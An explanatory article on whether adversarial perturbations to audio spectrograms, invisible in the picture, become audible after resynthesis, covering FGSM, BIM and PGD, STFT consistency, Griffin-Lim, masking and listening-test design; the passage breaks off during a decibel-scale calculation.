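# Are adversarial changes that cannot be seen in a spectrogram audible once it is turned back into sound?

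## What does it mean to attack a spectrogram without being noticed?

A spectrogram is a picture of a sound, with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and brightness showing how strong the sound is at each frequency and moment. Many programs that classify recordings, for instance by musical genre or type of street noise, take spectrograms as input and process them with neural networks of a type first developed for photographs. An attacker can make such a network err by adding a small, calculated change, called a perturbation, to the spectrogram, even though a person comparing the original and altered pictures sees no difference. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

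An invisible change to a photograph goes unnoticed because people look at photographs, but people listen to recordings. Whether a change to a spectrogram is audible can be judged only after the spectrogram is converted back into sound, which is called resynthesis. A change that nobody can see may still be audible. Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) raise this question in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, after attacking spectrograms of music and finding that the changes could not be seen. In *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2020) require only that the perturbation of a spectrogram be too small to see. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), on attacks against speech recognition, supports its claim that listeners would notice nothing partly by comparing spectrograms, with a correlation of 0.9733 between the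 clean and altered versions of a single sample. That correlation measures how similar the two spectrograms look, not whether a person could tell the recordings apart.

Published listening tests have given different results. Four people who listened to attacked music noticed a difference in every pair, while listeners to attacked speech did hardly better than guessing. To judge whether these results contradict each other, we need to know what the attacker changes, in what units, and what the experimenters asked their listeners.

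### From waveform to spectrogram

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a computer records the voltage many thousands of times a second. The resulting list of numbers is the waveform. Koerich and colleagues used music sampled 22,050 times a second and cut it into five-second segments, each a list of 110,250 numbers.

The short-time Fourier transform, or STFT, rearranges this list. It takes a short stretch of the waveform, a frame, and works out which mixture of steady oscillations would add up to it. Then it moves along a little, usually by less than a whole frame so that neighbouring frames overlap, and does the same again. In symbols, the value for frequency k in frame m is

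X(k, m) = Σ x[n + mH] · w[n] · e^(−2πikn/N), with n running from 0 to N − 1,

where x is the waveform, N the length of a frame, H the distance from one frame to the next, and w a window, a set of weights that usually fades the frame in and out at its edges. In the music experiment N was 512 samples, about 23 thousandths of a second, and H was 256. Each five-second segment gave 431 frames with 257 frequencies in each, spaced 43 Hz apart.

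Each of these cells holds a complex number, which gives a magnitude and a phase. The magnitude is the strength of the oscillation, and the phase is where the oscillation is in its cycle when the frame begins. The phases must be right for the frames to join up into the right waveform, because two equal oscillations add up to one of double strength when they are in step and cancel to silence when they are exactly out of step.

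A spectrogram keeps the magnitudes of the short-time Fourier transform (STFT), or their squares, and discards the phases. This is why *A Survey of Deep Learning Audio Generation Methods* (2024) counts the STFT as invertible and the spectrogram as not. Turning an altered spectrogram back into sound therefore requires phases, either from the original recording or from an estimate, such as one made by the Griffin-Lim algorithm. Even then, probably no real waveform has exactly the altered magnitudes.

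A spectrogram can show magnitudes on a linear or a logarithmic scale. The usual logarithmic unit is the decibel (dB), 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the magnitude, so magnitudes of 1, 0.1 and 0.001 become 0, −20 and −60 dB. A magnitude of 0.001 is indistinguishable from black on a linear grey scale but has its own shade on a logarithmic one. The scale also determines how a small change affects the magnitudes. Adding 0.01 to a linear magnitude raises loud and faint cells by the same amount, whereas adding 1 dB multiplies either by about 1.12.

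Most classifiers convert the spectrogram further, into a mel spectrogram. The mel scale spaces frequencies roughly as people judge pitch. Frommholz, Seipel and colleagues (2023), in *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification*, give the example that going from 250 to 500 Hz sounds like a doubling of pitch, while a tone at 1,300 Hz has to rise to about 8,000 Hz to sound doubled. Overlapping triangular filters, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, sum neighbouring frequencies into bands. Koerich and colleagues used 64 filters, which reduced 257 rows to 64. Taking the logarithm of the result gives the log-mel spectrogram. The summing loses more information, since many different sets of magnitudes give the same total for a band.

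*Deep Learning for Audio Signal Processing* (2019) described log-mel spectrograms as the dominant input in deep learning, ahead of raw waveforms. Both are still used, and *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) sorts detectors of faked speech into those that work on raw audio and those that work on spectrograms. A network that slides small square filters over the spectrogram is usually called a 2D network, and one that slides filters along the waveform is called a 1D network. Neither seems clearly more accurate. Frommholz and colleagues trained one of each on ten classes of urban noise and got about 55% correct from the waveform and about 54% from the log-mel spectrogram.

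A perturbation of a waveform is itself a sound, so an attacker can listen to it directly. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) uses the methods described below to perturb speech waveforms and attack systems that identify people by their voices. The paper reports that larger perturbations are more effective but easier to perceive. A perturbation of a spectrogram is a pattern of slightly lighter and darker cells, and how it sounds depends on the pattern, the phases and the method of resynthesis.

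### How the attacker computes the change

The standard attacks come from work on images. They all start from the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is for a given input and its correct label. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the network fixed and adjusts the input to raise it.

To do this efficiently, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss would rise if any given cell of the input became slightly brighter. Computing the gradient requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its internal parameters. Joshi and colleagues distinguish this from black-box access, where the attacker sees only the labels that the system returns, and from grey-box access, where the attacker knows some parts of the system but not others. An attacker without white-box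 access can sometimes compute the perturbation on a substitute network, and it often works on the real one too.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest recipe, the Fast Gradient Sign Method or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, J the loss, and ∇ₓ J the gradient. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction, +1 or −1, for each cell. The constant ε (epsilon) is the largest change the attacker allows in any cell, in the cells' units, and FGSM changes every cell by that full amount. In Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example, ε was 0.007, the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

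They attribute the effect of such small changes to the network behaving, over small distances, much like a weighted sum of its inputs. If there are n cells and the weights have an average size of m, changing each cell by ε in the direction that matches the sign of its weight shifts the sum by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of cells, even though the limit on each cell, ε, stays fixed. The linear spectrogram of a five-second segment of music has 110,767 cells, so with ε and m both at 0.01, the sum would move by about 11. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

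Suppose a toy spectrogram has two frequencies and two frames, with linear magnitudes between 0 and 1. The magnitudes are 0.80 and 0.60 in the low row and 0.10 and 0.01 in the high row. The gradients of the loss are +0.5 and −1.2 in the low row and +0.1 and −0.3 in the high row. If ε is 0.02, FGSM brightens the cells with a positive gradient by 0.02 and darkens the other two by the same amount. This would take the last cell to −0.01, but a magnitude can't be negative, so the attacker sets it to 0. The loss rises by approximately 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1.2 + 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.039. Because FGSM ignores the size of the gradient, it changes the 0.10 cell by as much as the 0.60 cell, even though the 0.10 cell adds only 0.002 to the loss and the 0.60 cell adds 0.024, more than half of the total rise.

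Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, refined the method by repeating it in small steps. In their Basic Iterative Method, or BIM, the attacker computes a fresh gradient after each step of size α and then clips the result:

x′ (next) = clip(x′ + α · sign(∇ J(x′, y)))

Clipping moves any cell that is more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range, and any cell below the scale's minimum or above its maximum back to that bound. For the same four cells, with α = 0.01 and three steps, the first step follows the signs given above. We assume that the gradient at the new point has changed sign in the high row and keeps those signs for the third step.

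| Cell | Original | FGSM | BIM, step 1 | BIM, step 2 | BIM, step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, frame 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Low, frame 2 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| High, frame 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| High, frame 2 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The third step would have taken the low row to 0.83 and 0.57, but clipping returns it to 0.82 and 0.58. The high row ends only 0.01 away from where it began. BIM can finish with a smaller perturbation than FGSM under the same ε because its later steps can reverse the first one where it was a poor choice.

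Projected gradient descent (PGD) is closely related to BIM. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the same update but starts from many random points within ε of the original, to check that the attack has not stopped at a poor solution. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences.

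None of these formulas includes a measure of what people can hear or see. They relate to perception only through the choice of ε. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at 16 or below, on a scale from 0 to 255, reasoning that people would see such a change as slight noise, if they saw it at all. This rule is sensible for photographs. Esmaeilpour and colleagues apply the same clipping formula to spectrograms, again with 255 as the top of the scale. There, ε limits how much a shade of colour may change, but it doesn't directly limit how loud the change may be.

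### Signal-to-noise ratio, threshold and masking

The most common measure of how loud a perturbation is, relative to the recording that carries it, is the signal-to-noise ratio or SNR. One computes it on the waveforms, hence after resynthesis:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(RMS of the signal / RMS of the perturbation)

The root mean square (RMS) of a signal is the square root of the average of its squared samples. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. At 20 dB, the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's amplitude and a hundredth of its power. At 40 dB it has a hundredth of the amplitude, and at 14 dB about a fifth.

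The SNR is one number for a whole clip, although loudness varies within the clip. *TransferBreaker* (2026), a study of attacks on speech recognition, kept its perturbations at an SNR of 27 dB, about 1/500 of the energy of the speech, and spread them evenly over time. The paper suggests that a listener might faintly hear them in the pauses between words, where the hiss continues without speech. It bases this on a software rating of speech quality, 3.0 on a scale that ends at 4.5, rather than on listening tests, but the reasoning is plausible and rests on two facts about the ear.

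The first is that hearing has a threshold. In an otherwise quiet room, people can't hear a sound below a certain level, which depends on frequency. The ear is most sensitive at a few thousand hertz and much less sensitive in the deep bass and near the upper limit of hearing. The threshold is a level of pressure at the eardrum, but a waveform in a computer has no loudness until somebody sets the volume. Turning the volume up raises the signal and the perturbation together, so the SNR stays the same, but it may raise the perturbation above the threshold.

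The other is masking, in which a loud sound makes a quieter one inaudible if the two are close in frequency and occur at the same time. The effect continues briefly after the loud sound stops. A faint hiss at 1,000 Hz may be inaudible under a strong note at 950 Hz but clearly audible when the only other sound is a bass drum. Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) infer in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* that perturbations of equal magnitude can affect a listener differently depending on the surrounding sound. An attacker could exploit this by placing the change under the loud parts of a recording. FGSM does not do this, since it moves every cell by the same step.

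### How to find out whether a listener hears a difference

Asking listeners whether they notice anything can give unreliable answers. They tend to find a difference if they know one may be present, and may report none if they are tired or polite.

In an ABX test, the experimenter plays the original as A, the altered version as B, and then X, a copy of one of the two, and the listener says which one X is. Someone who hears no difference can only guess and will be right about half the time. A guesser gets 12 or more of 16 trials right in only about 4% of sessions, so a score of 12 is fair evidence that the listener hears a difference. A low score is weaker evidence that the listener hears none. A listener who hears enough to be right 70% of the time will still score below 12 in more than half of 16-trial sessions, so experimenters who find scores near 50% need many trials before they can call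 a perturbation inaudible.

Liu and colleagues used a different kind of forced choice, in which listeners heard a reference and two perturbed versions of it, then chose the version that sounded more like the reference. This method can rank perturbations, but it cannot show that any of them goes unnoticed, because listeners have to choose one version even when both are obviously distorted.

The same/different test, in which a listener hears two clips and says whether they are the same, is closer to the everyday question. Its weakness is that the answer depends on how ready the listener is to say "different" as well as on their hearing. Suppose two listeners each say "different" to 18 out of 20 altered pairs. On 20 further pairs in which both clips are identical, one says "different" once and the other 17 times. The first can hear the perturbation, but the second says "different" to nearly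 everything, so their original 18 answers are very weak evidence that they can hear it. Answers of "different" to identical clips are false alarms, and they can be counted only if some of the trials contain no difference. The ABX test does not count them either, but it makes them harmless because imagining a difference does not help a listener say which clip X matches.

In the music experiment, Koerich and colleagues asked listeners whether two clips were the same or different. Each pair contained an original and an adversarial version of the same song, in random order, and they do not mention including any pairs of identical clips. All four listeners said the clips differed, but they could have answered this way either because they heard the perturbation or because they assumed that each pair must differ in something.

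## What happens to the perturbation when the spectrogram is turned back into sound?

The four listeners in the music experiment heard waveforms resynthesised from the spectrograms the attacker had edited. Resynthesis changes the perturbation. Part of it disappears or spreads into neighbouring spectrogram cells, and some methods add distortion unrelated to the attack.

The main choice is where to take the phases from. People who edit magnitudes typically either keep the original phases or discard them, as Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2021) observe in *Beyond Lp clipping*.

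### Resynthesis with the original phase

Let A(k, m) be the original magnitude at frequency k in frame m, φ(k, m) its phase, and Δ(k, m) the attacker's change. If the picture was logarithmic, one first converts it back to linear magnitudes. Each altered magnitude then gets back the phase of its cell:

Y(k, m) = (A(k, m) + Δ(k, m)) · e^(iφ(k, m))

An inverse Fourier transform turns each column of Y into a frame of samples. Overlap-add then puts the frames back in their original positions and sums them where they overlap. The least-squares version multiplies each frame by the window again before summing, then divides each sample by the sum of the squared window weights at that position. If the STFT is unaltered, this gives back the original waveform exactly.

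These steps are all linear, so resynthesis from Y gives the original waveform plus the waveform that Δ · e^(iφ) would give by itself. Any difference a listener hears is therefore due to the perturbation. However, resynthesis usually changes the perturbation.

### Consistent spectrograms

Neighbouring frames share samples. When frames overlap by half, every sample away from the ends of the clip belongs to two frames, and the cells of both frames must be consistent with the same value for that sample. An attacker who edits the spectrogram cell by cell ignores this constraint.

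A waveform of three samples, 3, 1 and 2, can show the consequence. Suppose each frame is two samples long and the frames advance by one sample, so the middle sample belongs to both, and no window is applied. The Fourier transform of each frame gives the sum of its two samples and the first sample minus the second, and the phase is just a plus or minus sign. The first frame gives 4 and 2, and the second gives 3 and −1. The spectrogram holds the magnitudes of these values, which are 4, 2, 3 and 1.

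Suppose the attacker raises the first magnitude from 4 to 4.2 and leaves the others alone. The first frame now inverts to 3.1 and 1.1, while the second still inverts to 1 and 2. The frames give different values for the middle sample, and overlap-add averages them to 1.05. The resulting waveform (3.1, 1.05, 2) has magnitudes of 4.15, 2.05, 3.05 and 0.95. The first magnitude has risen by 0.15 instead of the intended 0.2, and each of the other three has changed by 0.05.

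A spectrogram, taken with its phases, is consistent if it is the STFT of some signal (*Audio Inpainting in Time-Frequency Domain with Phase-Aware Prior*, 2026). In *Explicit consistency constraints for STFT spectrograms*, Le Roux, Ono and Sagayama (2008) derived the conditions that a set of complex numbers must meet to be consistent. The toy spectrogram has only one condition, that both frames give the same middle sample. Least-squares inversion of an inconsistent spectrogram returns the waveform whose STFT is closest to that spectrogram, measured by the sum of squared differences over all cells. Both magnitudes and phases may change greatly in the process, according to *Frequency-Undersampled Short-Time Fourier Transform* (2020).

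FGSM changes every cell, and what remains of the perturbation in the sound depends on the pattern of signs. The four magnitudes have 16 possible sign patterns. Three of them give the following results with ε at 0.1, where energy is the sum of the squared changes.

| Change to the magnitudes 4, 2, 3, 1 | Waveform after resynthesis | Energy of the change that survives |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 3.1, 1.0, 2.1 | 100% |
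| +0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 3.0, 1.05, 1.9 | 75% |
| +0.1, −0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | 3.0, 1.0, 2.0 | 0% |

In the last row, the attacker has changed the whole spectrogram, but the sound is unchanged. A classifier that took the spectrogram as input would receive the full perturbation, while one that computed its own spectrogram from the sound would receive none of it. Of the 16 patterns, 6 keep all their energy, 8 keep three-quarters and 2 keep none. The average is three-quarters, which is also the ratio of sound samples to spectrogram cells.

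### How much of the perturbation survives

The redundancy of the STFT explains that agreement. Redundancy is how many numbers the STFT holds for each sample of the waveform. Marafioti, Holighaus and Majdak (2021), in *Time-Frequency Phase Retrieval for Audio*, compute it as the number of frequency channels divided by the distance between frames. For the music experiment described above, this is 512/256, or 2. (The 512 channels include the mirror images of the 257 stored rows.) Five seconds of music become about 220,000 real numbers, which describe only 110,250 samples.

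Those numbers cannot all vary freely. Yatabe (2020) explains in *Consistent ICA* that, if the STFT has TF cells and the signal has L samples, the consistent spectrograms occupy a subspace of L dimensions, and the inverse STFT removes any component in the other TF − L dimensions. If a perturbation's energy is spread evenly over all the dimensions, the share that survives is L/TF, or one divided by the redundancy.

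The role of the signs becomes clearer when one writes the energy out. Let P_ij be the change that appears in cell i, after inversion and a fresh STFT, for each unit of change to cell j. In the toy example P_ii was 0.15/0.2, or 0.75, and the other entries were 0.25 or −0.25. For least-squares inversion the surviving energy is

Σ Δ_i² P_ii + Σ Δ_i Δ_j P_ij,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different cells. If the signs of the perturbation are uncorrelated between cells, positive and negative terms in the second sum cancel on average. The first sum remains, and with a suitably normalised window P_ii is practically the same for every cell, namely one over the redundancy. The changes need not be equal in size, so the rule covers perturbations of a logarithmic picture too, as long as they are small.

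The mathematics is the same as for noise in redundant measurements, for which *Balanced frames* (2019) gives a formula. If K measurements describe a signal of d dimensions and each has independent noise of variance σ², the mean squared error after reconstruction is (d/K)σ², provided that the measurements form a tight frame. This means that their total energy equals the signal's, up to a known constant. "Suitably normalised" refers to this condition, which allows decibel values to be carried over from cells to samples. *A linearized approach to radial velocity extraction* (2023), an astronomy paper that applies the STFT to spectra of light, obtains a tight frame from a Hann window, a smooth bell-shaped curve, with 75% overlap. With 50% overlap, the plain Hann window needs a small correction, and Yatabe uses such a "tightened" version.

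The application to adversarial perturbations, and the figures that follow from it, are our own arithmetic and not published measurements.

| Overlap of frames | Redundancy | Energy that survives | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1/2 | 3 dB |
| 75% | 4 | 1/4 | 6 dB |
| 87.5% | 8 | 1/8 | 9 dB |
| 93.75% | 16 | 1/16 | 12 dB |

The recording itself loses nothing, so the SNR rises by the same number of decibels. The same edit at the same ε can therefore be noticeably quieter if the experimenters used heavily overlapping frames. At redundancy 2 the effect is modest, because the perturbation's amplitude falls by less than a third.

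Marafioti and colleagues offer some experimental support for the general trend, though they tested random noise, not attacks. They expected distortions that are uncorrelated between cells to partly cancel during synthesis. To check this, they added random errors to the phases of speech at redundancies of 2, 8 and 32, inverted the result and measured how far its spectrogram was from the original. With small and moderate errors, the spectrograms matched more closely at higher redundancies.

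The signs of the gradient in neighbouring cells are unlikely to be independent, however, because a 2D network applies the same small filter to a whole patch of cells. Where neighbours tend to change together in a way that fits the overlap, the second sum is positive and more than 1/redundancy survives. Yatabe describes the projection onto consistent spectrograms as a smoothing process, and illustrates it with a speech spectrogram from which he had randomly deleted half of the cells. Inverting it and taking a new STFT blurred the gaps into their surroundings. This process removes little from edits that vary smoothly from cell to cell. A slight treble boost, for example, multiplies whole regions of the spectrogram by nearly the same factor and survives almost entirely.

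Another experiment by Marafioti and colleagues suggests the same. They weakened 14 frequency bands by scaling the rows of the spectrogram, kept the original phases, and compared the resynthesised sound with a properly filtered version. The two became more similar as they increased the number of rows, which made the scaling change more gradually from one row to the next. So an attacker should expect to keep more of a perturbation than the table suggests if it forms broad patches, but may keep less if it flips sign from cell to cell, as happened with the last pattern in the toy example.

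### Resynthesis without the phase

If the phases are gone, the usual way to reconstruct them is the Griffin-Lim algorithm (1984). *Phase reconstruction from amplitude spectrograms based on von-Mises-distribution deep neural network* (2018) describes how it works. The algorithm first gives every cell a random phase, inverts the result to a waveform, and takes the STFT of that waveform. It keeps the phases from this STFT, replaces the magnitudes with the desired ones, and inverts again, repeating the cycle until little changes. Each round makes the spectrogram consistent and then restores the desired magnitudes, which usually makes it inconsistent again, though generally less than before.

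Masuyama, Ueno and Ono (2023) point out in *Signal Reconstruction from Mel-spectrogram Based on Bi-level Consistency* that artificially made magnitudes may not match any waveform, whatever the phases. Griffin-Lim can then only look for a waveform whose magnitudes are close. Like inversion with the original phase, it reproduces the attacker's edit only approximately, but it also introduces phase errors that affect the whole recording.

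The errors can be large. *Estimating a Signal from a Magnitude Spectrogram via Convex Optimization* (2012) found that the algorithm often fails to recover a signal even from its true magnitudes, because it stops at a solution that no small adjustment improves. Several attempts from different starting points often fail too. In speech, the errors add reverberation and a hollow, smeared quality called phasiness. *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018) reports that for artificially created magnitudes, the algorithm may never reach high quality, even with more rounds.

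The artifacts that Griffin-Lim adds can mislead a listening test. If the experimenter compares an untouched recording with an attacked one that has been through Griffin-Lim, a listener may hear the reverberation and correctly answer "different" even though the perturbation is inaudible. The music experiment of Koerich and colleagues is open to this doubt because Griffin-Lim added noise to the audio. A fairer comparison puts the clean spectrogram through the same algorithm, with the same starting phases, because different random phases can turn the same spectrogram into different waveforms. The 1/redundancy rule does not apply here, since it assumes that the phases stay fixed and that the recording and the perturbation can be inverted separately.

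In their attack on speech recognition, Abdullah and colleagues run only the perturbation through Griffin-Lim, so phase errors can distort only the perturbation and not the recording. They compute a candidate perturbation as a waveform, take its STFT, and scale each cell according to what the recording should mask. They then use Griffin-Lim to turn the scaled perturbation back into sound and add it to the recording.

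Before Griffin-Lim can begin on a mel spectrogram, one must first estimate the magnitude at each frequency from the band totals. In the music experiment, this would mean finding 257 magnitudes per frame from 64 totals. The standard method, as implemented in the Librosa software, searches each frame separately for magnitudes of zero or more whose band totals match the mel spectrogram as closely as possible. Masuyama and colleagues note that in common settings this problem has no unique solution, and that the method ignores how adjacent frames relate. The magnitudes it finds usually don't match those of any real waveform, and Griffin-Lim then has to fit phases to them.

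They used PESQ, a software rating of quality on which higher is better, to measure the loss of quality in unaltered speech. Speech rebuilt by this two-stage method scored 3.31 from 80 mel bands and 3.82 from 160. When they estimated the magnitudes and phases together, so that the overlap between frames could constrain both, the scores rose to 3.68 and 4.06. Some of the loss is therefore due to the two-stage method and some to the small number of bands.

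An attacker who edits a mel spectrogram therefore sets only the total for each band. The inversion software determines how the change is distributed among the rows within the band, and so whether it sounds something like a tone or a hiss. If the attacker instead perturbs the waveform before it is converted, summing the rows into bands may remove the perturbation's fine detail. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) used this effect in *WaveGuard*, a defence against attacks on speech recognition. It converts incoming audio to a mel spectrogram and back, transcribes both versions, and raises an alarm if the transcripts differ too much. The mel conversion resisted attackers better than most of the others they tried, even when the attackers knew about the defence.

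### An attack confined to spectrograms of real sounds

An attacker can also restore the spectrogram's consistency while computing the perturbation. *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen, 2015) describes an early attack on networks that recognise musical genres, which does this at every step. The researchers wanted their adversarial examples to be recordings, not just altered inputs to a network.

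Their spectrograms had frames of 1,024 samples that overlapped by half, which gives a redundancy of 2. They attacked fully connected networks, which judge one frame of 513 magnitudes at a time, and convolutional networks, which slide filters over 100 frames, or about 2.35 seconds. The attacker picks a genre and changes the magnitudes step by step so that the network grows more confident in it. Unlike FGSM, the method uses the size of the gradient as well as its sign. Each step has three parts:

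1. Move the magnitudes a short way along the gradient, and set any that have become negative to zero.
2. Attach the phases of the original recording, invert to a waveform, take a new STFT and keep its magnitudes.
3. If the total change is now too large, shrink it towards the original.

The second part is one round of the Griffin-Lim cycle, with the original phases in place of random ones. Kereliuk and colleagues found a single round sufficient in practice. The third part enforces a lower limit on the SNR. If X stands for all the original magnitudes and Z for the altered ones, the attacker must satisfy

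‖Z − X‖ ≤ ‖X‖ / 10^(SNR/20),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. With the limit at 15 dB, which they used in most of their experiments, the change may have up to 18% of the amplitude of the original, or about 3% of its energy. Unlike an epsilon, this limit applies to the whole clip, so the attacker may put a large change in a few cells and none in the rest. It also applies to magnitudes, and shrinking them can make the spectrogram slightly inconsistent again. The attack stops when the network's confidence in the chosen genre reaches 90%, or after 100 steps.

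They tested it on two collections with ten genres each: GTZAN, a standard set of 30-second excerpts, and the Latin Music Database. In the first two rows below, the attacker drew target labels at random, so that the system would be right a tenth of the time. In the last two, the attacker always aimed for a wrong answer, needed only 50% confidence, and had practically no limit on the SNR.

| System | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Mean SNR |
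|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, GTZAN | 49% | no better than chance | 23.0 dB |
| Convolutional, Latin music | 63% | 41% | 15.8 dB |
| Fully connected, Latin music | 63% | 3% | 37.8 dB |
| Convolutional, Latin music | 63% | 21% | 9.6 dB |

In the GTZAN experiment, a separate classifier made the final decision from features that the network had computed. The attacker fooled this classifier without knowing anything about it. Fooling the convolutional networks required far larger changes, for reasons that Kereliuk and colleagues were still investigating. Training the networks on adversarial examples hardly helped. Under attack, the fully connected network went from 3% to 6%, and the convolutional one stayed at 21%.

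In a further experiment they took ten recordings, among them the Rolling Stones' "Wild Horses", and tried to make the classifier assign each one to every genre in GTZAN. They succeeded in all cases but one. The average SNR was 34.5 dB when they required 50% confidence and 26.8 dB when they required 90%, so the more confident errors needed perturbations nearly 8 dB louder relative to the music.

Kereliuk and colleagues put these recordings online and reported what they heard themselves. They found the perturbations "certainly perceptible", unlike those in the well-known work on images, but called the distortion very minor and said that pitches, rhythm, lyrics and instruments all stayed the same. The largest differences were at high frequencies. In one example, the network misclassified an excerpt from a Mozart symphony as reggae. The SNR was 21.1 dB, and the two spectra were very similar apart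 from some marked deviations at high frequencies.

Making a perturbation correspond to a real sound evidently does not make it inaudible. At every step, the second part of the method removes whatever no waveform could produce, and the attacker keeps adding to what remains until the network produces the desired output. The resulting perturbation consists almost entirely of changes that resynthesis preserves, so one cannot expect inversion to reduce it by another 3 dB.

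Three researchers judged the changes audible, but they knew which recordings they had altered and ran no blind test. Their judgment still deserves some weight because they had set out to learn whether they could produce adversarial examples perceptually identical to the originals, and they reported that they could hear the difference.

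## Why can a change too small to see be loud enough to hear?

If an attacker changes every cell of a spectrogram by 1% of its full range, the picture can look untouched while the recording has an obvious hiss, because people notice different things when they look and when they listen. How much the visible and audible effects differ depends largely on whether the attacker worked on a linear or a logarithmic scale.

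### What viewers miss and listeners notice

An ordinary screen can show 256 shades of grey, numbered from 0 for black to 255 for white. The latest medical screens show up to 4,096, according to *Monitor displays in radiology*. People probably can't tell all 256 apart, although estimates vary widely. *Seeing or believing in hyperplexed spatial proteomics via antibodies*, a study of how people read microscope images, cites published estimates of about 870 and about 30 distinguishable shades. In its own test, experienced observers could not reliably distinguish even 64 shades, which would be four levels apart on an ordinary screen. They viewed plain tinted squares, so the result may not apply exactly to a spectrogram.

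The smallest visible change also depends on the background. *GreedyFool* (2020), which describes an attack on image classifiers, uses a formula for it. If L is the brightest grey level among a pixel and its eight neighbours, the threshold is

17 · (1 − √(L/127)) + 3 for L up to 127, and

3 · (L − 127)/128 + 3 for L above 127.

The formula gives a visibility threshold of 20 levels on black, 3 on mid-grey and 6 on white, so by this measure a change of two and a half levels is invisible everywhere. Viewers are least sensitive to changes in black areas, which in a linear spectrogram are the quiet parts of the recording.

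How visible a change is also depends on its pattern and the background. *Learning to Observe* (2019) points out that noise is much easier to notice on a plain background than on a textured one. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* illustrates that fine patterns are harder to see than coarse ones at reading distance, and that a background hides a pattern best when the two are similar. A perturbation that flips sign from cell to cell is about as fine a pattern as a spectrogram can hold, so someone glancing at five seconds of music as a single picture is unlikely to notice it.

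Hearing covers a very wide range of levels. *How Exceptional Is the Ear?* (Bergevin, Freeman and Coffin, 2025) reports that the softest audible sound and one that readily causes damage differ by about 120 dB, which is a factor of a million in pressure and 12 orders of magnitude in energy. For vision, it gives a difference of about 8.5 orders of magnitude between a dark night sky and a bright daytime one.

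An 8-bit picture on a linear scale covers a much smaller range of levels. Its smallest step is 1/255 of the peak magnitude, which is 48 dB below the peak, and any cell more than about 54 dB below the peak rounds to black. If the loudest cells of a recording play at 90 dB, a sound at 30 dB can be audible in a pause though the picture shows nothing there.

The ear can't use its whole range at once, as Bergevin and colleagues also note, and louder sounds mask some faint noise, but only noise near them. According to *DOMPTEUR* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021), the ear can take up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover from a loud sound. Noise that continues through a half-second pause is therefore likely to become audible before the pause ends. Noise in a frequency band where the music has no energy may be audible throughout.

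### The same small step in loud and quiet cells

A worked example shows how this affects an attack on a linear spectrogram. Its figures, and those in the rest of the comparison between scales, are illustrative calculations, not measurements.

Suppose the loudest cell in a spectrogram has a magnitude of 1, the root mean square over all cells is 0.05, and the attacker uses FGSM with ε = 0.01. If the spectrogram is drawn with 0 as black and 1 as white, each cell changes by 0.01 × 255, or about 2.5 grey levels. According to the *GreedyFool* formula, nobody should see the change.

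A loud cell at 0.5 rises to 0.51, an increase of 20 · log₁₀(0.51/0.5), or 0.17 dB. A quiet cell at 0.001 rises to 0.011, 11 times its original magnitude, an increase of about 21 dB. If the attacker moves the quiet cell down instead, it stops at zero. Faint, even sound in the recording thus becomes a scattered mix of cells that are either silent or far louder than before.

FGSM moves each cell by 0.01, so the root mean square of the perturbation is 0.01. The signal's is 0.05, which gives an SNR of 20 · log₁₀(0.05/0.01), or 14 dB. With a redundancy of 2 and signs that are uncorrelated between cells, resynthesis removes half of the perturbation's energy and raises the SNR to 17 dB. The SNR may be slightly higher because cells near zero cannot move down by the full step. If half of all cells are nearly black and the attacker tries to lower half of those, a quarter of the spectrogram hardly changes,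 which adds a little over 1 dB.

Suppose someone plays the recording in a quiet room at an average level of 70 dB, where 0 dB is the softest sound audible at the ear's most sensitive frequencies. The perturbation is then at about 53 dB while the music is loud. In a pause, about half of the cells can't be lowered, so the perturbation falls by roughly 3 dB, to 50 dB. Divided evenly among the 257 frequencies of the music experiment, that is about 26 dB in each. A listener should easily hear it between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, where Bergevin and colleagues place the ear's greatest sensitivity.

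The attacker would have to make ε twenty times smaller, or 0.0005, to bring the noise in each of those rows down to the threshold. That is about an eighth of a grey level, too small for an 8-bit picture to record. Even that estimate would be optimistic, because the ear adds up energy from neighbouring frequencies. A noisy room or a steady hiss in the recording would help the attacker, since either could cover the perturbation in the pauses.

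### A step measured in decibels

Now suppose the attacker works on a logarithmic picture that covers 100 dB from black to white. An ε of 1% of the range is again about 2.5 grey levels, but now it means 1 dB. A step up multiplies the magnitude by 1.122 and a step down multiplies it by 0.891, so the changes are +12.2% and −10.9% of whatever was in the cell. If the attacker moves half the cells each way, the root mean square of the change is

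√((0.122² + 0.109²)/2) ≈ 0.116

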